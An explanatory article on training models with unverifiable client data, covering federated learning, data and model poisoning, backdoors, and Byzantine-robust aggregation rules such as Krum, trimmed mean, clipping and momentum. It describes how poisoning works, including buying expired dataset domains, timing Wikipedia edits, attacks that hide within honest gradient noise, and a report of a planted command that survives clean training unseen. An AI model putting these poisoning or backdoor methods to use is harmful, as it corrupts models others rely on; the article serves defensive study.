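# Training machine-learning models on client data that cannot be verified

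## The problem of training on data nobody can check

Machine learning fits a model to examples, whereas programmers wrote the rules of older software by hand. The examples often come from people and organisations the trainer cannot check, such as phone users, hospitals, annotators and people who write web pages. Some of what they supply is wrong, and a few of them may have made it wrong on purpose. Rachid Guerraoui, a computer scientist at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, asks in EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without trusted data*: "can we build trustworthy AI systems without trusting any individual source of data?" He answers yes. Other researchers answer no, or yes on different conditions, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing how training works and where outside data enter it.

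### How examples become a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $w$. A phone keyboard's model may have ten million of them, a large language model many billions. A loss function scores the model on each example. If the task is to predict the next word, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that the user in fact typed. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss $F(w)$ small, and the usual method is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla F(w)$ holds one number for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the trainer takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

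$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla F(w)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. The gradient is an average over examples, so a false example shifts the next step just as a true one does, and nothing in the computation distinguishes the two.

In this basic form the trainer holds all the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed an alternative at Google, which they named federated learning. The best data for a phone keyboard are what people type on their phones, and that includes passwords and private messages. In their scheme the examples stay where they are. The parties that hold them are the clients, and a server coordinates the work in rounds:

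1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each client starts from those parameters and runs gradient descent on its own examples, in one pass or several.
3. Each client sends back the change it has arrived at, its update.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and begins the next round.

Clients with more data count for more. If $n$ clients take part and client $i$ holds $m_i$ of the $m$ examples, the new model is the weighted mean of the clients' models:

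$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m} \, w_{t+1}^{i}$$

When every client takes exactly one step on all its data, averaging their models is equivalent to one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. With more local steps the two are no longer equivalent, but McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. They found that averaging two neural networks works when both start from the same parameters, as they do in every round, although in general the mean of two networks can be far worse than either.

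A single extreme value can shift a mean a long way. In EPFL's example, three temperature sensors read 6, 7 and 9 degrees and a fourth reads −20, so the mean is 0.5, far from every reading. A client that sends a large enough false update can do the same to every parameter of a model. Researchers have designed many aggregation rules that resist this, but plain averaging remains the norm. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated platforms from industry and universities and reports a defence against hostile updates in only three.

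### Three ways in

Federated clients are one source of data that nobody can verify. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one Japanese-language model for Gboard, Google's keyboard, took 38 days and 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, and that 8.5 million different phones contributed. Hospitals use the same technique to train on medical records, and banks use it to detect fraud. These systems have far fewer clients, and each client is a known institution.

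Google has since moved the computation of gradients from phones to servers. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted examples, and sealed server hardware trains the model on them. The hardware decrypts the data only for programs published in advance. An attacker who controls a phone can still submit false data but can no longer falsify a model update. Google's staff still cannot look at the examples.

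People also upload data openly to a central trainer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, collects the documented attacks of this kind. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter. Someone submitted many near-copies of one piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, until it misclassified that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning after release, so the attackers could observe the systems they were attacking.

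The last route is collection, from the web or from paid annotators. Large image datasets are often only lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that many of the addresses had expired and were for sale. For $60 they could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. Wikipedia snapshots are also vulnerable because they copy articles in a predictable order. A vandal can edit a page minutes before it is copied, and the false text stays in the snapshot even after a moderator removes it from the site. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted checks that a file is unchanged since indexing, but these checks can't detect a page that was already false when it was indexed.

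In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size, but people have since begun trying. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty program code to AI companies' crawlers. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to such methods gathered 46,000 followers within eight months. AdNews also reports one success, in which a search engine's AI summary said that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence about training, because such summaries usually draw on pages fetched when the user asks the question.

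### Why the trainer cannot simply look

In federated learning, privacy prevents the server from inspecting clients' data. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot identify which client sent an unusual one. These limits make ordinary debugging harder too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, gives the example of a bug that inverts the pixels of every image on a device. An engineer with access to the images would notice the bug at once, but a federated server cannot detect it directly.

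Web data are public, but the larger collections contain billions of examples, too many to check. Often there is also nothing to check them against. For a next-word model, the right answer is by definition whatever the user typed next. A company pays annotators to judge which of two replies is better because it has no record of the correct judgement.

What remains is to look for contributions that differ from the rest, and here honest clients get in the way. One person's phone does not hold a fair sample of everyone's language, and one hospital's patients are not a fair sample of all patients. The term for this is heterogeneity: the extent to which honest clients' data, and so their updates, differ from one another. A common measure takes the gradient $\nabla F_i(w)$ of each honest client and averages its squared distance from the mean gradient $\nabla F_H(w)$ of all the honest clients, whose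 set is $H$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \left\lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \right\rVert^2$$

If every client drew its examples at random from one common pool, the figure would be close to zero for clients with plenty of data, and variation among honest updates would do little to hide a false one. In real deployments the figure can be large. A user who writes in a rare dialect may send updates as far from the average as those of a broken phone, and a filter that removes the phone's updates for that distance will also remove the user's. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes this as a conflict between robustness and fairness.

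### Error, fault and malice

Most bad data are accidental. Errors are wrong content from a working system, as when somebody mistypes a blood pressure or accidentally taps "not relevant" on a recommendation. Faults are problems in the system itself, such as a dead sensor, a buggy preprocessing step, or an update corrupted by the network. Malice differs from both because an attacker can adapt, for example by studying the server's filter and choosing the most harmful data that will pass it.

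Theorists often cover all of these by assuming that $f$ of the clients are Byzantine, a term from the study of unreliable computer networks, meaning that they may send anything at all, through fault or malice. A guarantee against $f$ Byzantine clients also holds against $f$ careless ones. However, a defence built for the worst conceivable client may discard good data even when nobody is attacking.

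Attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts examples, and the training computation then runs correctly on them. In model poisoning, the attacker falsifies the update itself, sending one that was not computed from any data in the way the protocol requires. Control also varies within data poisoning. An annotator chooses labels but not examples, whereas someone who writes a malicious file chooses the example but not the label, which a virus scanner assigns. Poisoned data also produce an update, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates withstands poisoned data too. But falsifying updates takes more work. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that the attacker has to break into a phone's software, while a data poisoner only has to use the phone.

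Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack makes it fail only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an attacker can add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them "bird". Anyone who then adds the mark to a picture of a green car can make the model classify it as a bird. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary property of the input, such as a car being green, so the model classifies every green car as a bird and nobody needs to alter the picture.

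The more attackers know about a model and its training, the better they can tailor the poisoned data. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker fully knows the model and the training method, black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box when the attacker's knowledge is in between. Conventional federated learning reveals a lot to clients because the server sends the current model to every client it picks. A client in a network of millions of phones may be picked only once, but a hospital in a group of ten takes part in every round and can adjust its attack between rounds. An attacker who publishes a poisoned web page usually gets one attempt and never sees the model beforehand.

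### Four things "trustworthy" can mean

Much of the disagreement between researchers arises because they guarantee different things. Theorems about Byzantine clients mostly guarantee that the trained model will be close to the one that the honest clients' data alone would have produced, or will do nearly as well on those data. The gap depends on $f$ and on heterogeneity. These theorems do not guarantee the quality of the honest data, so if all the honest annotators share a mistake, the model will learn it.

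Engineers more often ask for good average accuracy on test examples, which is easy to measure but also easy to misread. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model for recognising handwritten characters that reaches 85% accuracy without interference and 78 to 82% under attack. Its operator would see only the lower figure and assume it was the best the data allow. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how a model handles rare inputs, and a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

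A certificate is a proof that a given prediction will stay the same however an attacker alters up to a stated number of training examples or clients. One method splits the training data into, for example, 100 separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. If 70 vote for one answer and 30 for another, an attacker who alters 19 examples can change at most 19 votes, so the first answer still wins by at least 51 to 49. That answer may still be wrong, and a model that gave the same answer to every question would have a perfect certificate but be useless. Certified methods also lose accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy with no attacker, while two certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1%.

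The hardest promise is the absence of hidden behaviour, because it has to hold for inputs that nobody thought to test. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which a planted command survived later training on clean data and never appeared in response to ordinary requests. Closeness to the honest model does not rule out hidden behaviour either, since a model can lie within the permitted distance and still fail on a handful of chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also report that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is in principle indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a model learns to link a sticker with "bird" in the same way that it learns to link a logo with a brand.

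Guerraoui and many others in distributed computing hold that an honest majority of clients is enough if the server replaces the plain mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. An opposing view is that no rule can secure large models trained on open data from very different people. Some researchers would have the server collect a small set of examples that it has checked itself and judge every contribution against them. Others would limit how much any one client can change the model, without trying to identify the honest clients. Cryptographers and hardware designers want each contribution to come with evidence that it follows the rules, which the server can verify without seeing the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that attackers on deployed systems control too few clients to do much damage, and that simple defences that need little computation are enough.

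## The case that an honest majority is enough

Guerraoui's group has argued since 2017 that a server can train a good model without trusting any single client, if most clients are honest and their data are similar. "We believe that the majority of data is good," Guerraoui told EPFL. Nobody knows which data is good, and the group's method does not try to find out. It replaces the server's averaging step with an aggregation rule whose result a minority of clients cannot change much, and leaves the rest of training unchanged. Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot (2024) wrote a textbook on designing such systems, and researchers at Berkeley, Cornell and elsewhere have proved related theorems.

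The four temperature sensors in the earlier example read 6, 7, 9 and −20. The broken one pulled the mean down to 0.5, although the other three average 7.33. The median is the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values if the count is even. Here it is 6.5. If the broken sensor read −20,000, the mean would fall to about −5,000, but the median would still be 6.5. If it read 1,000, the median would be 8. Whatever the fourth sensor reads, the median stays between 6.5 and 8.

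A false reading can still shift the median, but only within limits set by the honest readings, which are narrow here because those readings are close together. If the working sensors had read 6, 7 and 60, a false fourth reading could have put the median anywhere from 6.5 to 33.5. The argument therefore holds only if honest clients are similar as well as numerous.

### Rules for combining updates

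An update contains one number for each parameter of the model, so the server has to combine long vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first proved that no weighted average is safe. If every client's update has some weight, a single Byzantine client that knows the other updates can choose its own so that the average equals any vector it likes. Changing the weights does not help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero.

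The simplest alternative is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In an example from *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a Byzantine client sends their mean with the signs reversed, (−4, −5, −6). With $f = 1$, the trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 for the first parameter and averages 1 and 4. The full result is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), compared with an honest mean of (4, 5, 6), so the attacker shortens the step but doesn't reverse it.

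Taking the median of each parameter separately can discard changes that honest clients send. Suppose three honest clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every parameter is zero, so the model does not change, whereas the mean would have changed each parameter by 1/3.

The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a single point in space. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* defines it as the point $v$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances to the updates $x_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one:

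$$\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \lVert v - x_i \rVert$$

Squaring the distances in the same formula would give the weighted mean, with distant updates pulling harder than near ones. Without squaring, the strength of an update's pull does not depend on its distance. This version has no closed-form solution, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a variant of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly averages the updates, each time giving less weight to those far from the previous result.

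Norm clipping limits the length of each update. The server picks a threshold $\tau$, shortens every longer update to length $\tau$ without changing its direction, and then takes the ordinary mean. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain why this works in an idealised case. If no honest update is longer than $\tau$, clipping leaves all of them unchanged, and a fraction $\delta$ of Byzantine clients can shift the mean by an amount of the order of $\delta\tau$. In practice honest updates can be long simply because the model still has much to learn. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore measure length from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and call the method centred clipping:

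$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the last temperature estimate was 7 and the threshold is 3. The working sensors differ from 7 by −1, 0 and 2, and the broken one by −27, which the rule clips to −3. The average correction is −0.5, so the new estimate is 6.5. This rule works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the clipped values, whereas the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need every update separately.

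The guarantee for centred clipping covers at most about 10% Byzantine clients, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) object that choosing $\tau$ requires knowing in advance how noisy the honest updates are.

The server could instead choose among the updates, for example by examining every group of $n-f$ updates and averaging the most compact one. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, there are only 45 groups, but with 25 clients and 11 Byzantine there are about 4.5 million. Picking the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others takes less computation, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat this method. One sends a vector far from the rest,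 which moves the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends a vector at the new centre, which the server then picks.

Their own rule, Krum, ignores remote vectors when it scores an update. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, and it works as follows:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
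3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the rest.

The proof requires $2f+2<n$, so four sensors are too few. If a fifth sensor reads 8, Krum scores each reading against its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 5 for the reading of 6, 2 for 7, 2 for 8, 5 for 9 and 1,405 for −20. Krum breaks the tie between 7 and 8 by client number, and either result is 0.5 away from the honest mean of 7.5.

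Krum keeps only one client's update per round, so it discards most of the honest clients' work. Practitioners generally prefer MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=4$, it returns exactly 7.5 in this example.

### How far a minority can move the result

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common yardstick for these rules, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, refined it into a single number for each rule, the robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$. It compares the rule's squared error with the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case:

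$$\kappa^* = \sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S} \frac{\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}$$

Here $R$ is the rule, $S$ is any set of $n-f$ updates, and $\bar{x}_S$ is their mean. The worst case covers all possible updates. It also covers all choices of $S$, because the server does not know which clients are honest. If 6, 7 and 9 are the honest sensor readings, the median's squared error is 0.45 times their variance. If −20, 6 and 7 are honest and 9 is false, the honest mean is −2.33 and the ratio is 0.50. The plain mean's coefficient is infinite.

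No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, as a small case shows. Suppose ten clients, two of them Byzantine, each send one number, and eight send 0 while two send 1. If the two 1s are false, the eight honest clients agree exactly, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0. But the two 1s may instead be honest and two of the 0s false, in which case the honest mean is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same ten numbers. Its squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the variance, which equals $f/(n-2f) = 2/(10-4)$.

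As $f$ approaches half of $n$, the bound grows without limit. If five clients send 0 and five send 1,000, a server with no other information cannot tell which five to believe, so it cannot tolerate half of its clients being Byzantine. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a server with some verified data can tolerate even a Byzantine majority. When honest clients differ, however, the limit can fall below one half. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit of $1/(2+B^2)$, where $B$ describes how fast the differences grow with the gradient.

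Actual rules do worse than the minimum. For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, Bareilles and colleagues proved that Krum's coefficient lies between 1 and 7.8, and that MultiKrum's, with $m=8$, lies between 1.33 and 4.4. Their version of the score counts one neighbour more than the original. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from these bounds which rule is better at this size. The variance in the denominator is also not small for a large model, because it sums the differences among honest clients over all parameters.

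The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero as the fraction of attackers, $f/n$, falls, because a rule that trims almost nothing is almost the mean. The coefficients of Krum and the two medians do not shrink to zero, and in the medians' case this is because a median differs from a mean even when every client is honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that a rule that follows the majority of updates can ignore a minority of the data even when there is no attacker. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and resampled it so that half the examples came from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. They then shuffled the data and spread them evenly over 16 honest clients, each computing its gradient from one example at a time. In a typical round, most of the gradients came from the two most common digits. Krum and the two medians followed those gradients, so the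 model learned only those digits, and its accuracy stopped at 75%, exactly their share of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not capped at 75%. Using one example per step exaggerates the problem, because larger batches would make honest gradients more alike.

### From one round to a trained model

A bound on the error in one round leads to a guarantee for the whole training run. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on heterogeneity, as measured by the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. Allouah and colleagues proved that if every honest client computes its gradient on all its data, and the server's rule has coefficient at most $\kappa$, then after $T$ rounds the server can pick out a model $\hat{w}$ with

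$$\lVert \nabla F_H(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\bigl(F_H(w_0) - F^*\bigr)}{T}$$

$F_H$ is the average loss on the honest clients' data, $w_0$ is the starting model, $F^*$ is the lowest possible honest loss, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The last term approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The term $4\kappa G^2$ remains however long training runs, unless the honest clients' gradients are identical, which makes it zero. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$.

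In this case, "trustworthy" has the earlier meaning of being close to the model that the honest clients' data alone would have produced. A small gradient means that a further training step on honest data would change the model only slightly. Ordinary neural network training guarantees no more than this, because finding the lowest possible loss is computationally infeasible. A backdoor remains possible, because a trigger that never occurs in honest data has no effect on the honest loss.

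The guarantee can also be numerically weak. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and MultiKrum's bound of 4.4, the squared gradient may be as large as about $18\,G^2$. Suppose instead that one of the eight honest clients, a hospital, trains alone until its own gradient is zero. The squared distance between its gradient and the honest mean gradient is one of eight terms whose average is at most $G^2$, so the squared honest gradient at its model is at most $8\,G^2$. The theorem's worst-case guarantee is therefore weaker than what the hospital could secure by training alone. Real attacks may do far less damage than the bound permits, but the theorem alone is not a reason to join a small and varied group.

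Collaboration has a clearer value when all honest clients draw their data from one common source. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, measured how far the learned parameters lie from the ideal ones. If each of $n$ clients holds $s$ examples, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

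and they proved that the trimmed mean reaches this limit for losses with a single, well-defined minimum. A client on its own would have an error of about $1/\sqrt{s}$. A hundred honest clients together reduce that tenfold. If ten of the hundred are Byzantine, both terms in the bracket equal 0.1, and the reduction is fivefold. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show what the EPFL position promises at its best: attackers make the data less useful, and the honest clients still gain a good deal by pooling them.

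### Mixing updates before combining them

When clients differ, the remaining error is proportional to $\kappa$, so lowering $\kappa$ is worth some effort. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, a step the server carries out before applying any of the rules. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself. For the four sensors, that means averaging the three nearest readings. The readings 6, 7 and 9 all become 7.33, and −20 becomes −2.33, the average of −20, 6 and 7. The median of the new values is 7.33, exactly the honest mean.

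They proved that mixing turns a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ into one with coefficient at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

With one Byzantine client among 100, mixing lowers Krum's bound from 5.9 to 0.56, but with two among ten, it raises the bound from 7.8 to 17.6. The bound can improve only when fewer than one client in nine is Byzantine. Mixing then brings any of the rules within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum.

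In experiments, mixing helped well beyond that range. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and gave each client a very different mixture of digits. They ran five attacks against each rule. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging one and the order of each rule's coefficient. Random guessing gives 10%, and training without attackers reached 98%.

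| Rule | Coefficient, without constant factors | Worst accuracy, rule alone | Worst accuracy, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | $\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 58% | 75% |

An earlier method, which averages randomly chosen groups of updates before applying a rule, scored 36% to 43%. Mixing did not always help. Against one attack, the geometric median scored 92% alone and 81% with mixing, but another attack lowered its score without mixing to 58%.

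The theory explains little of this. With four Byzantine clients among 17, the formula for $\kappa'$ guarantees no gain. The trimmed mean already had a coefficient of the best possible order, yet only Krum and the coordinate-wise median gained more accuracy. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain its improvement better than a worst-case one. Under attack, even the best combination lost 19 percentage points on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning.

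With mixing, a moderate error can do more harm than an extreme one, which matters for what attackers do. Suppose the broken sensor reads 4 instead of −20. Now 4 is among the three values nearest to 6, so both 4 and 6 become 5.67, while 7 and 9 become 7.33. The median is 6.5. The extreme error did less harm because it was easy to exclude.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

Early work on these rules concentrated on Byzantine updates that lie far from the others. In 2019 two other research groups published attacks, *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, whose false updates stay close to the honest ones. These attacks exploit the noise in ordinary training. Honest clients compute each gradient from a small random batch, so their updates differ even when their data come from the same source. Any rule has to tolerate differences of that size, and a false update within that range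 looks like an honest one computed from an unusual batch.

One such update does little harm, but attackers can push in the same direction every round, so their small shifts add up. Honest noise varies in direction and largely cancels out over many rounds. The rules described so far use only the current round's updates, so they cannot detect a steady push, which is visible only across rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds. Even when the loss has a single minimum, the error of such a method can stay at or above the order of

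$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training runs. Here $\delta$ is the fraction of Byzantine clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradient noise and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. The intuition is that a server without memory sees a crowd of updates in which a few lean one way. It would see the same thing if all clients were honest and the noise occasionally produced large values in that direction. To tell the two situations apart, it has to know whether the same clients lean that way each time.

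Their remedy was an old technique called momentum, moved from the server to the clients. Each honest client sends a running average $m_t$ of its gradients instead of the latest gradient $g_t$:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, and the variance of honest noise falls by about a factor of 100. Suppose honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attackers' push has a size of 0.5. In a single round, the noise hides the push. After averaging, the honest updates vary by only about 0.1, so a constant push of 0.5 lies far outside their usual range. If the attackers shrink the push to stay within that range, it does correspondingly less harm.

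Averaging includes old gradients, which were computed for earlier versions of the model and may point in an outdated direction. A higher $\beta$ brings honest clients closer together but moves all of them further from the true gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues found a setting that balances the two effects. They proved that, for honest clients with identically distributed data, momentum combined with any of six robust rules brings the expected squared gradient as close to zero as desired, for any $f < n/2$. The choice of rule still affects speed. When attackers are few, the guaranteed convergence rate for the trimmed mean improves as more clients join, as it does in ordinary training. The rate gets worse for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and a variant of Krum, because these rules don't cancel noise by averaging.

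They also ran 1,512 image-classification experiments, each five times. In the main comparisons, five of the 15 clients were Byzantine on MNIST and five of the 25 on CIFAR-10. Robust rules with $\beta = 0.99$ were nearly as accurate as training without attackers under all four attacks tested. Without momentum, the same rules failed against some attacks, especially *A Little Is Enough*. A rule that lacked the robustness property did just as badly with momentum as without it. High momentum protected centred clipping from *A Little Is Enough* but made it much worse against clients that had swapped the labels on their data.

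The momentum result depends on two conditions. First, clients must take part repeatedly under a stable identity. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that if different clients can be Byzantine in each round, their lower bound also applies to methods with memory. A group of hospitals easily meets this condition, but in the Gboard training run described earlier, the average phone took part only about twice and had almost no history to average. Second, honest clients must differ only by chance. If one hospital treats mainly children, its gradients differ from the other hospitals' in the same direction every round, and averaging over time makes that difference stand out just as it exposes an attacker.

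### Testing the rules

A theorem covers all attacks but gives little information about typical damage, so choosing between rules also takes experiments. Published experiments are hard to compare because researchers write their own code and choose their own attacks. González and colleagues built ByzFL, an open-source Python library, to test the rules under the same conditions. It includes all the families of rules described above and several others, and offers clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing as preliminary steps. Users choose how many clients are Byzantine and how unevenly to distribute the data, from a random split to one in which clients hold very different classes.

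The attacks include reversed gradients, swapped labels and the two that hide within honest noise. For those two, the library can also search for the strength that moves a given rule's output furthest from the honest mean. Without that search, an attack may fail against a rule only because its fixed strength was wrong for that rule.

For a given number of Byzantine clients and level of heterogeneity, ByzFL tests each rule against every attack the user has selected. It records the highest test accuracy reached during each run and scores the rule by the lowest of these figures. One example had ten honest clients with very different data and two Byzantine clients, and the server used a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing. This combination did well against the tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but poorly against two other attacks, so testing it against only the first would have made it look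 safe.

The score is still somewhat generous. Taking the highest accuracy during a run assumes that the operator stops training at the best moment, which is hard to identify without trusted test data. The "worst" result is also only the worst among the selected attacks, and new attacks keep appearing. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report that attackers who never communicate still got past eight defences on six datasets.

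Guerraoui does not present the tools as finished. He thinks today's AI should not be used for medicine, transport or anything else where failure is dangerous, and says that for such uses "we are far from the point where we can stop worrying about safety". He would like Switzerland to certify AI systems with software like ByzFL before anyone relies on them there.

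## The case that large models cannot be secured on open data

Guerraoui also co-wrote *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which argues for the opposite conclusion, that a large model trained on open data cannot be both highly accurate and secure. In the paper, a secure model is one that a minority of hostile contributors cannot shift far and that does not reveal what any one contributor wrote. A developer could still have security by accepting a much less accurate model, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect that nobody competing on accuracy will do so.

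Their argument has four premises. Three are observations about how people build large models, and the last connects training to estimating an average, a problem for which theorists have proved limits.

### From user data to a problem about averages

Large models need more text than anyone has verified. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia has 4 billion words and that all the world's books have about 10 trillion, many of them in unreliable books. A billion people who each type 300 words a day write a hundred times as many words in a decade as all those books contain. Half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media conversations and 27% from web pages, compared with 13% from books and 4% from Wikipedia. Some contributors to open data are also fake, and Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. The premise that large models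 need unverified text describes current practice, but a developer could train on less.

The next premise is that the most accurate models have enough parameters to memorise their training data, including false examples. The evidence is mostly experimental, though some theory suggests that memorisation may be necessary for good predictions on new inputs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add a rough estimate in the spirit of Alan Turing. The brain has about $10^{15}$ synapses, so if conversation needs only 1% of them, a model would need about $10^{13}$ parameters. They call this an oversimplification, and it does not show how small a good model can be.

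The third premise is that honest users differ greatly. People complete "vaccines are" or "the greatest tennis player is" differently, and collecting more text from each person does not remove the disagreement. Small samples make users' gradients differ even more. If single-example gradients vary by $\sigma$ in each of $D$ parameters, a gradient computed from $m$ examples typically lies $\sigma\sqrt{D/m}$ from that user's true gradient. For a billion parameters and a thousand examples, that distance is $1{,}000\,\sigma$.

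The last premise is that secure training is no easier than estimating an average when some of the inputs are false. The two problems are related because every training step averages gradients. They are identical when each client holds a vector $x_i$ and the loss is the squared distance between $w$ and $x_i$, since the best $w$ is then the mean of the vectors. A method that could secure every learning problem would therefore also secure the mean, and earlier work by several of the same authors proved that the two problems are equivalent in general. That does not show that any particular problem, such as predicting the next word, is as hard as the general one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that training a large model is "unlikely to be easier".

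### What the theorem about averages proves

Suppose that $f$ of $n$ clients are hostile and that every vector lies within a distance $\Delta$ of zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that for any aggregation rule $R$ there are inputs for which its result misses the honest mean $\bar{x}_S$ by at least

$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta$$

The proof resembles the earlier example with ten clients. Let 999 clients send the same vector of length $\Delta$, and let one client send its opposite. If that one client is hostile, the honest mean is the majority's vector. If it is honest and one of the others is hostile, the honest mean is $2\Delta/999$ away from the majority's vector. The rule gives the same result in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least $\Delta/999$.

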